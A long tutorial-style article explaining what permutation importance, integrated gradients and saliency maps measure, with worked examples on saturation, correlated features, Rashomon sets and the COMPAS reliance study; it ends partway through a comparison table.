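# Permutation Importance, Integrated Gradients and Saliency Maps: What They Measure and Where They Mislead

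## What does it mean to credit a model's output to its inputs?

Feature attribution methods score each input of a machine learning model by how much it mattered to the model's output. They are part of explainable AI, the field that studies why models behave as they do. Engineers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and scientists use them to look for patterns in the data.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a typical example in *RISE*. ResNet50, a popular image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. When they scored each pixel for its contribution to the "cow" output, the high scores were on a black sheep. The network had classified only the white sheep as sheep, perhaps because its training images included few black ones.

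Three of the most used methods are permutation importance, saliency maps and integrated gradients. Each returns one number per feature, but the numbers measure different things.

### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a mathematical function that takes in an example and returns an output, or prediction, such as a house price or the probability that a photograph shows a goldfish. Its features are the separate inputs, such as the columns of a table (age and income, for instance), the pixels of an image, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the right answers, or targets, for a large set of examples.

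Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines loss as a measure of how far a prediction is from its target. Squared error is a common choice when the prediction is a number. If a model predicts 11 and the target is 8, the prediction is off by 3 and the squared error is 9. Averaging the loss over a whole dataset gives the model's average error.

The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each feature. The gradient of 3a + 2b is (3, 2) everywhere, but a neural network's gradient varies from input to input. Attribution uses the gradient of the output with respect to the features, with the model's parameters held fixed. Training instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters.

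A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It matters whether an attribution explains a logit or a probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers, uses logits. One reason it gives, for a companion technique, is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises that probability to 0.98, although the first logit has not changed.

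*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers that give each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". The definition needs a baseline because blame involves a comparison. When we blame the rain for a flood, we picture the same day without rain. It is much harder to picture a pixel as absent, because a pixel always has some colour. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), every method that splits a prediction into a sum of contributions needs such a reference point, whether or not its users state one.

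A model's output can be credited to its input features, to training examples or to components inside the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these as three related kinds of attribution.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation local if it concerns one specific prediction, and global if it concerns the whole model or the process that generated the data. Saliency maps and integrated gradients are local. Permutation importance is global, and it needs targets because it is computed from the loss. The two local methods don't need targets, so they apply as readily to wrong predictions as to right ones.

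A feature can rank high in a local explanation and low in a global one. Suppose one loan applicant in five hundred has a past bankruptcy, and the model turns down everyone who has one. Bankruptcy decides that applicant's case, but shuffling the bankruptcy column would barely change the model's average error, since almost every entry is the same. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, therefore uses "disagreement" only for explanations of the same kind, which excludes a gap between a local score and a global one.

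### The model or the world

A model that predicts well has captured something about the world, but its attributions may not show which features matter outside the model. Ewald and colleagues imagine a data scientist who wants to learn which features matter for bike rentals from 731 days of records. She trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it accounts for about 90% of the variation in daily rentals. She then computes permutation importance and retraining importance, which is the rise in error when she trains again without a feature. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six features, but in different orders, so she still cannot tell which feature matters most for bike rentals.

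Part of her trouble is that permutation importance describes the particular forest she trained. The documentation page *Permutation feature importance*, for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that the score reflects a feature's importance to a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value. Another good model may rely on other features. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. A narrow range gives information about the prediction problem that a single model's score may not provide.

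Feature rankings can vary widely between good models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three top-ranked features differed, and 8.0% of the pairs had no top-three feature in common. If sex ranks in the top three for one model but not the other, a fairness audit will flag one and pass the other, although both put the same person in the same class. Both audits may be correct, because the two models may really work differently.

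Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, presented the distinction as a choice that the user has to make. They studied Shapley values, attributions from game theory that average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The calculation must fill in values for the features not yet added, and it can either ignore the features already added or choose values that fit them. They compared the two methods on a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under the first method but received credit under the second, because it correlates with features that the model did use.

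Which answer is better depends on who is asking. Someone refused a loan has to deal with the bank's model, including its quirks. Chen and colleagues tested this case on data from LendingClub, a lending site, by setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The applicant's predicted risk of default fell much faster under the ranking that ignores correlations. However, the test nearly guarantees this result, because for a linear model the score behind that ranking is the change in output when the feature moves to its average.

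Their biological case is more informative. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Scores that account for correlation recovered more of the true genes, and a biologist cares about those genes, not about which of several similar ones the lasso kept. The type of model also matters, because an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, spread the credit without needing such scores.

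*ExplainerPFN* (2026) is at the far end of this range. It estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, without running the model on new inputs. The paper states that these attributions can only be true to the data.

### Faithful or plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

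An explanation can help people do their jobs better without identifying the inputs behind a model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heat map, which colours the words of a text by score, that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the model's decisions, but users find the maps of content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and do better.

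It is just as easy to reject a correct attribution because it looks wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that may have labelled a photograph "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road would then be correct, but anyone who graded it against an outline of the car would mark it down. They proposed two automatic scores that don't rely on human judgement. The deletion score measures how fast the output falls as a tester gradually removes the top-ranked features. The insertion score measures how fast the output rises as the tester adds those features to an empty or blurred input. On both scores, a faster change indicates a better attribution.

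Such scores are proxies, since nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the mismatched top-three lists in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* would count against the attribution method, but the assumption looks too strong for that use because models that agree on one person's class can compute quite different functions.

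Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

### Three methods on one small model

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records the rise in the model's average error. A saliency map, in its original form, scores each pixel of an image by the size of the gradient of one class's logit with respect to that pixel. Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline.

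Take a model of plant growth with two features, litres of water (x1) and doses of fertiliser (x2). It predicts growth in centimetres:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2

Water helps only up to the first litre, and each dose of fertiliser adds half a centimetre. For a plant that received two litres and one dose, the input (2, 1), the model predicts 1.5 cm.

Permutation importance also needs a dataset. Suppose each plant received either 0 or 2 litres and either 0 or 1 dose, independently and with equal chances, and grew exactly as the model predicts. The model's error is then zero before any values are shuffled.

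| Method | What it compares | Water (x1) | Fertiliser (x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | This plant and the same plant after a tiny change | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | This plant and a plant that received nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | Every plant, before and after it takes on another plant's value | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The gradient ranks fertiliser first, and the other two methods rank water first. All three rows are calculated correctly. The gradient for water is zero because a drop more would do nothing for a plant that has already had two litres, an effect known as saturation. That score exactly describes how the model responds to small changes, even though a gardener would find it absurd. The water term is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues in different notation, which they used to show that a feature can change the output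 and still have a gradient of zero.

Compared with a plant that received nothing, water contributed 1 cm and fertiliser 0.5 cm, which add up to the predicted 1.5 cm, a property called completeness. Permutation importance also ranks water higher, but by four to one instead of two to one. Shuffling either input gives half the plants a wrong value for it. A wrong water value changes the prediction by 1 cm and a wrong fertiliser value changes it by 0.5 cm, and squaring these errors increases the ratio between them.

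The methods also use different units. The gradient is in centimetres per litre or per dose, integrated gradients is in centimetres, and permutation importance is in square centimetres, so the 0.5 in one row can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.5 in another.

Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error". The rankings differ because the methods make different comparisons, and changing the comparison changes the ranking. If integrated gradients starts from a plant that had one litre of water and no fertiliser, water scores 0. If every plant in the dataset had either one litre or two, shuffling the water column doesn't increase the model's error. Taking the gradient at half a litre instead of two gives water a score of 1 and fertiliser 0.5.

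## What does permutation importance measure?

In the plant example, permutation importance gave water a score of 0.5 because the model's average squared error rose from 0 to 0.5 when the plants exchanged water values. Every permutation importance score is a difference of this kind. The procedure in the user guide of scikit-learn has these steps:

1. Fit the model, and do not change it afterwards.
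2. Compute its average error on a dataset with known targets.
3. Shuffle one feature's values among the examples. Leave the other features and the targets where they are.
4. Compute the model's average error again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results. The importance is this average minus the error from step 2.
6. Put the column back in order and move on to the next feature.

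For measures such as accuracy, where higher is better, the subtraction goes the other way.

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so permutation importance shuffles a feature's column instead of removing it. The shuffled column contains the same values but no longer carries information about the targets. The method also takes little compute, since it needs only a few extra rounds of predictions and no retraining.

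### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance for random forests. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. The sample leaves out about a third of the examples, called the tree's out-of-bag examples, which can serve as test data. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among each tree's out-of-bag examples and ran the examples through that tree. He then classified each example by majority vote of the trees that had not trained on it, and reported the feature's importance as the percentage rise in the misclassification rate.

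One of his datasets held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the task was to predict each member's party. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

On a diabetes dataset, the ranking was a poorer guide to which features to keep. It put feature 2 first, feature 8 second and feature 6 third. With only feature 2, the error was 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Feature 8 repeated some of the information in feature 2.

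More versions of the forest measure have appeared since then. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, Breiman and Cutler stopped using the misclassification rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) showed that the main software versions converge to different quantities as the dataset grows, so two packages can disagree however much data they are given.

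Fisher and colleagues gave a definition that works for any model. Take two random examples, a and b. Give b the value that a has for feature x1, and let b keep its target y and its other features x2. The switched loss is the model's expected loss on such hybrids, and the original loss is its expected loss on unaltered examples:

e_switch = E[L(f, (y_b, x1_a, x2_b))]

e_orig = E[L(f, (y_b, x1_b, x2_b))]

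Here L is the loss, f is the model and E means the average over all such pairs. Fisher and colleagues use the ratio e_switch / e_orig, which they call model reliance. A ratio of 2 means the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means it does not change. Many of their results also hold for the difference e_switch − e_orig, which is the permutation importance in the steps above. The ratio has no units, but it is undefined when the original loss is zero, as it was for the plant model.

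A ratio below 1, or a negative difference, means the model does better after the shuffle. This can happen if the model has learned a relationship backwards, such as by treating a feature as a sign of high targets when it is a sign of low ones. In a small dataset, a useless feature can also score slightly below zero by chance.

### A formula for linear models

For a linear model with squared error, a short calculation replaces the shuffling. Suppose the model multiplies feature x by a coefficient β, and let r be its error on an example before the shuffle (the target minus the prediction). Replacing x with another example's value x′ changes the prediction by β(x′ − x), so the new squared error is

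(r − β(x′ − x))² = r² − 2rβ(x′ − x) + β²(x′ − x)²

Now average over all examples. The first term is the original error, which the subtraction removes. The second averages to zero if the errors have no linear relationship with the feature, and least-squares fitting guarantees this on the training data. In the third, the average squared difference between two independent draws of a feature is twice its variance. So

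importance = 2β² × variance of x

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) states this result for models fitted by least squares. The factor of 2 arises because the original value and its shuffled replacement both vary. Setting the feature to its average for every example would raise the error by only half as much.

Hooker and Mentch use a test model with ten features, each uniform on [0, 1], and coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Each feature has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 2 × 1 × 1/12, or about 0.167, and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 2 × 2.25 × 1/12 = 0.375. The table compares the difference with the ratio for a model that has learned the coefficients exactly. The targets contain random noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1, as in the original test model, or 1.

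| Coefficient | Difference | Ratio, noise of 0.1 | Ratio, noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 17.7 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 38.5 | 1.38 |

The model uses the features in the same way in both ratio columns, but noisier targets shrink the ratio because they increase the original error. The difference stays the same, although it exaggerates gaps between coefficients, since tripling a coefficient multiplies the importance by nine.

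The variance in the formula is calculated from the data, so the same model's features can have different importance scores on different datasets. If a feature covered only the range from 0 to 0.5, its importance would fall to a quarter of its value. Switching from metres to centimetres has no effect, because the smaller coefficient offsets the larger variance.

### Total sensitivity and interactions

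The formula has a counterpart for models of any shape. It uses the total sensitivity index, a quantity from the study of computer simulations. This index is the variance that would remain in the output, on average, if we fixed every feature except one. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that permutation importance equals twice this index if the loss is squared error, the model predicts perfectly, and the features are independent. If the features are correlated, an ordinary shuffle gives twice a different index, and permutation importance equals twice the total sensitivity index only if the new values fit each example's other features.

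The plant example meets all of these conditions. With fertiliser fixed, the model's prediction takes two values 1 cm apart with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 and the importance of water is twice that, 0.5. With water fixed, the two values are 0.5 cm apart, so the variance is 0.0625 and the importance of fertiliser is 0.125.

Requiring perfect prediction is stricter than necessary. Noise that no feature could predict adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, so it cancels, just as r² did in the linear case. A model that has learned the wrong function is a bigger problem, because its mistakes can vary with the feature, in which case they don't cancel.

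*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) applies the same result to a table whose features are the decisions researchers make when they analyse data. The table contains every combination of decisions, so the features are independent, and the model reproduces the table exactly. The paper also shows how the total index treats interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features together. The output's variance can be split into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to combinations. A feature's total index is the sum of all the parts that involve that feature.

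An interaction counts in full toward the importance of each feature involved. For example, a staircase lamp with two switches is on (1) when the switches are in the same position and off (0) when they are not. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. A model that applies this rule has no error. If we shuffle the first switch, half the examples get the wrong position and their predictions are off by 1, so the switch's importance is 0.5. The second switch also scores 0.5. If we shuffle both columns together, keeping each pair of positions intact, the model is again wrong half the time, so the importance of the pair is 0.5, half the sum of the separate scores.

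Permutation importance scores are not shares of a total, although bar charts can make them look that way. A feature can also have a high score without being informative on its own. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on unless we also know the position of the other. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about medicine: a treatment with an average effect of zero can still matter for prediction if it helps some groups of patients more than others.

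### Choices that change the score

Before computing permutation importance, the user has to choose a dataset, a loss, a number of shuffles and a way of grouping the features.

On training data, the score includes whatever the model has memorised. Suppose a model has learned its training answers by customer number. Shuffling those numbers would ruin its predictions for the training customers, so the feature would score highly, although it can't help with new customers. On data held out from training, such as Breiman's out-of-bag examples, the feature would score about zero. The scikit-learn guide suggests that features with this pattern may be causing the model to overfit. Fisher and colleagues show that the same data can be used to train the model and measure importance if the dataset is large enough for the complexity of the models, but held-out data are safer when available.

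The choice of loss matters most when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and one feature identifies them perfectly. Shuffling that feature makes the model flag a random 1% of payments. Its accuracy falls only from 100% to about 98%, which makes the feature look minor, but the share of frauds it catches falls from 100% to 1%. Accuracy also stays the same when shuffling changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted class, such as when the probability of the right answer drops from 99% to 60%.

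The scikit-learn guide computes permutation importance with three measures of model performance on a linear model of diabetes progression. Under R², the share of variation that the model accounts for, the top features are a blood measurement (0.204), body mass index (0.176), blood pressure (0.088) and sex (0.056). The model's total R² is 0.356. Mean squared error gives the same order, with scores from about 1,014 down to 277, but this doesn't add support for the ranking because R² is a rescaled squared error. The third measure, percentage error, can rank the features differently. It keeps the first three in order, but sex drops off the list because its score is no longer more than two standard deviations above zero.

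Those standard deviations come from repeating the shuffle 30 times. The default is five, according to Debian's source file *_permutation_importance.py*. A single shuffle can mislead badly on a small dataset. With four plants, one for each combination of water and fertiliser, shuffling the water column can by chance give all, two or none of them a wrong value, so the importance comes out as 1, 0.5 or 0. Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces this variation, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with different patients or plants, or with a model retrained from scratch.

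Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness of shuffling by averaging over every pairing of one example's feature value with another example's remaining data. They exclude pairings of an example with itself because including them would bias the estimate. As a shortcut for large datasets, they suggest splitting the data in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves.

Finally, the user can shuffle several features as a block, as with the two switches. This makes sense when several columns describe one thing. If three yes-or-no columns encode whether a car is red, blue or green, shuffling only one of them creates cars with two colours or none. Shuffling a block also helps to measure how far a model relies on a group of features, such as all of a patient's blood tests.

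### One model among many good ones

Even with all of these choices fixed, the score still depends on the particular fitted model. Suppose a table contains two identical features, x1 and x2, that are uniform on [0, 1], and the target equals their shared value. The models x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 all predict the target perfectly. By the linear formula, the importance of x1 is 0.167 in the first model, 0 in the second and 16.7 in the third.

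Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues measure it with model class reliance, the range of reliance on a feature across all good models in a chosen class. A model counts as good if its expected loss is at most a tolerance ε above the reference model's, and the good models in the class form the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little increase in loss. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. The class needs some limits because, as the third model above shows, the top of the range would otherwise grow without end as the coefficients get larger.

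Fisher and colleagues mainly applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its model is secret, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. They used data on 3,373 of these defendants to look for models that predict the COMPAS score, not reoffending. They used 500 defendants to train a reference model from a flexible class and the other 2,873 to measure reliance, and set ε at about 10% of the reference model's loss. They shuffled race and sex together as one block, and shuffled age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony as another. They report reliance as a ratio.

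| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Retrained without the block | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range across good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56%. The ranges for the two blocks do not overlap, though their confidence intervals do slightly. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score, and a smaller role than the other block.

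To say this about COMPAS itself, they have to assume that their class contains a good model that relies on each block as much as COMPAS does. They tested a similar assumption in simulations by trying to capture a curved function's reliance with a class of straight-line models. Their intervals were typically two to four times as wide as ordinary ones, and worked under moderate curvature but failed when it was stronger.

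The choice of blocks is a more serious limit. As Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, if police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the number of prior offences partly stands in for race, yet the analysis counts it among the acceptable variables. The low figure for race and sex therefore does not show that COMPAS treats the groups alike.

### Stable scores across good models

The range of a feature's importance across good models can change substantially when the data are resampled. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 random resamples from one synthetic dataset of 124 examples and found every good decision tree for each. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that good models don't need it, and from 0.33 to 0.36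 in another, which suggests that they do.

To address this, they compute the feature's importance in every good model for each resample, then average the resulting distributions. In simulations with a known true function, intervals from a single training set contained the true importance in 95% of checks on new data. Each of the five rival methods missed at least one feature almost entirely.

They then applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors to find genes that predict how much virus a cell produces. The top gene, LINC00486, had no previous link to HIV in the literature, and its importance was above zero in 78.4% of the pooled distribution. Ranges from single resamples included zero 96.2% of the time, so those ranges could not have picked it out. More than a fifth of the distribution came from good trees that gained nothing from the gene, so it is a lead for laboratory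 work, but not every good model needs it.

The method needs a full list of good models, which in 2023 could be made only for decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. Partial lists may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, scoring features by removing them instead of shuffling them. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a tau of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, and the ranking from the best 100 had a tau of 0.64. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 good linear classifiers for a synthetic problem with 1,000 features. Features 599 and 600 got similar scores across the collection, a sign that they were nearly interchangeable.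 *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends this line of work to influences that are missing from the dataset.

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) propose averaging the predictions of several models and computing importance once for the combined model, instead of combining the models' importance scores. This clearly improves retraining importance, because the combined model predicts better and its scores improve as a result. Their theory predicts little gain for permutation importance, because the same model's excess error is present before and after the shuffle and cancels. The cancellation requires that any combination of values a shuffle can create could also occur in the real data, which is not true when features are strongly correlated.

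## What goes wrong when correlated features are shuffled?

Shuffling a column can create impossible examples. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still returns a prediction for each one, and permutation importance counts the error like any other. Statisticians call this extrapolation, or predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data.

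Shuffling can make the model extrapolate on a large share of the examples. Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. In the original data, their values differ by more than 1.34 in about 3 examples in 1,000. Shuffling one column raises that share to about a third. Test data contain almost no examples like these, so a low test error doesn't show that the model predicts them well. Two models with equal test errors can get different importance scores just because they extrapolate differently.

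A linear model extrapolates along a straight line, but a random forest cannot. Each tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training examples in each one. If two features are strongly correlated, the training examples lie close to a diagonal, and a rectangle that covers an empty corner contains examples only near its edges. Suppose the target depends only on x1, and the forest has to predict for an example with a high x1 and a low x2. Some trees average training examples with a similar x1 and others average examples with a similar x2, so the prediction falls in between. Shuffling x2 therefore changes many predictions, which raises x2's importance score even though x2 has no effect on the target.

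Neural networks are less predictable in regions without training data, which is one reason Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue against shuffling in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. When they trained 100 small networks on the same correlated data, the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners of the feature space than near the data. This variation adds to the error after a shuffle, and so raises the importance score.

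### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker and colleagues tested permutation importance on the ten-feature model from the previous section, in which x1 to x5 have a coefficient of 1 and the other five features have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They compared a version with independent features to one in which x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The target formula is the same in both, so a ranking by coefficient would still tie x1 and x2 with x3, x4 and x5.

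Permutation importance ranked x1 and x2 higher in random forests and neural networks when the two features were correlated. This should not happen in a linear model, where permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and variance. Extrapolation is only part of the cause in the forests. The trees also split on x1 and x2 more often, because two correlated features that both raise the target produce a strong joint signal.

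Borgonovo and colleagues reran the test with 2,000 training examples and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. When x1 and x2 were correlated, their scores rose for the random forest but changed little for the linear model and the neural network. The network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, and the forest explained 85%. A network that has learned a linear function this well probably extrapolates it well too, so networks don't always have this problem. The forest overrated the correlated pair in both studies.

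Hooker and colleagues also ranked 14 features in a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the finished forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Presumably the new forest could get much of the same information from the season and the month. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which would have been the worse choice. In the daily rental data that Ewald and colleagues used, however, temperature stayed among the top six features even under retraining.

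### A high score for an irrelevant feature

Permutation importance can be high for a feature that has no relationship at all with the target. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a model of two features. Let the target y and the feature x1 be independent standard normal variables, let x2 be an exact copy of x1, and let the model be

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2

On the original data this model always predicts 0, so its average squared error is the variance of y, which is 1. No model could do better, because neither feature carries any information about y. Shuffling x1 replaces it with a new value, x1′. The error becomes y − x1′ + x2, which combines three independent variables, each with variance 1, so the average squared error is 3. The importance of x1 is 3 − 1 = 2.

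Nobody would design such a model, but training can produce one. Ewald and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with five features, in which x2 was a near-perfect copy of x1, x4 was a noisier copy of x3, and the target was

y = x4 + x5 + x4·x5 + noise

A linear model with pairwise interactions, trained next, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in test data. It contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, although neither feature has anything to do with y. These terms cancel when the two features have the same value. By the linear formula, shuffling either feature adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to a test error of only 0.01. In this case the linear model gave the misleading importances, and a random forest trained on the same data did not.

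Permutation importance also missed a relevant feature in the same test. It gave x3 a score of about zero because the models relied on x4 instead, although x3 alone predicts y nearly as well.

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion warn that permutation schemes can produce false positives whenever the measured variables are correlated. In scientific work, a false positive can lead researchers to investigate the wrong gene or brain region.

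### Realistic replacements and retraining

Conditional permutation importance is one way to avoid impossible examples. It replaces a feature's value with one that fits the example's other features. For a retired person, the new age would come from the ages of retired people. The simplest version sorts examples into groups with similar values of the correlated features and shuffles only within each group. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that if many features are correlated, the groups have to be wide to contain enough examples, and wide groups make the model extrapolate again.

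Fisher and colleagues suggested a version without groups. It predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the examples, and adds them back to the predictions. Relative feature importance is more general because the user chooses which other features the new values must fit. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all of them gives conditional permutation importance.

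Retraining importance removes the feature's column and trains a new model. A variant shuffles the column before retraining, so that the old and new models have the same number of inputs. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled column.

All of these need extra modelling. Conditional importance needs a model of how the features depend on one another, and retraining needs a second model of the target. Hooker and colleagues wrote in their paper's subtitle that variable importance requires "at least one more model".

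The alternatives can give very different numbers. Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the target is x1 + x2 plus noise, and the model has learned both coefficients correctly. Ordinary shuffling gives x1 an importance of 2 × 1² × 1 = 2. Conditional importance depends on the variance of x1 among examples with the same x2, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The old value and its replacement both have this variance, so the importance is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Retraining the model without x1 raises its error by only 0.19, because the model can use x2 to predict the rest of the variation in x1.

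| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Permutation importance of x1 | Conditional importance of x1 | Retraining importance of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With large samples, shuffling and retraining gives the same results as the last column. Conditional importance is exactly twice retraining importance here, so the two rank features in the same order, at least in linear models.

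### Near-duplicates that both look useless

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. With a correlation of 0.99, removing x1 or x2 alone barely raises the model's error. An analyst would be badly wrong to drop both features because of these low scores, since a model retrained with neither has an error about 4 higher, which is 200 times the score of each. The separate scores don't measure this joint effect, so the analyst has to remove correlated features together and retrain to find it.

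Conditional importance can also distort the ranking of features. If the model includes an independent standard normal feature x3 with a coefficient of 0.25, the conditional importance of x3 is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. This is three times that of x1, although a unit change in x1 moves the prediction four times as far. Zhu and Apley use a similar example to argue that underestimating importance is as serious a fault as extrapolation.

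The same thing happens in the ten-feature simulation, for which Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true conditional importance of each feature. The importance of x1 and x2 fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rose to 0.9. A feature with half their coefficient scored 0.044, so conditional importance ranks x1 and x2 below it even when calculated perfectly. If the aim is to recover the coefficients, conditional importance puts the pair too low, whereas permutation importance put them too high in the forests.

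In their five-feature test, Ewald and colleagues found that conditional and retraining importance singled out only x5, and they count this result as correct. But the target is computed from x4, not from its near-copy x3, so x4 does add a little information that x3 lacks. In a perfect model, the conditional importance of x4 would be about 0.04, compared with 4 for x5, so it would be too small to see on their chart.

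Whether a low score for a near-duplicate is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. The score is useful to a hospital that already measures x2 and is deciding whether to pay for x1 as well, but it could mislead a biologist who wants a list of everything related to a disease.

### Which measure answers which question?

Ewald and colleagues separate three questions about a feature: whether it carries information about the target on its own, whether it adds information when all the other features are known, and whether it adds information when a chosen set of them is known. A doctor may want to ask all three about a blood marker, to learn whether it is linked to the disease, whether the test is strictly necessary, and whether a cheaper set of tests could replace it.

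You can't answer more than one of these questions with a single score. The table gives the conditions Ewald and colleagues proved for five measures. An ideal model is one that no other model could beat on the stated loss. Cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

| Measure | Question | When a non-zero score means yes | When a zero score means no |
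|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Information on its own? | The feature is independent of the others among examples with the same target | The same, and it is also independent of them overall, and the model is ideal for cross-entropy |
| Training on this feature alone | Information on its own? | The models are ideal for squared error or cross-entropy | The models are ideal for cross-entropy |
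| Conditional importance | New information beyond all the others? | Always | The model is ideal for cross-entropy |
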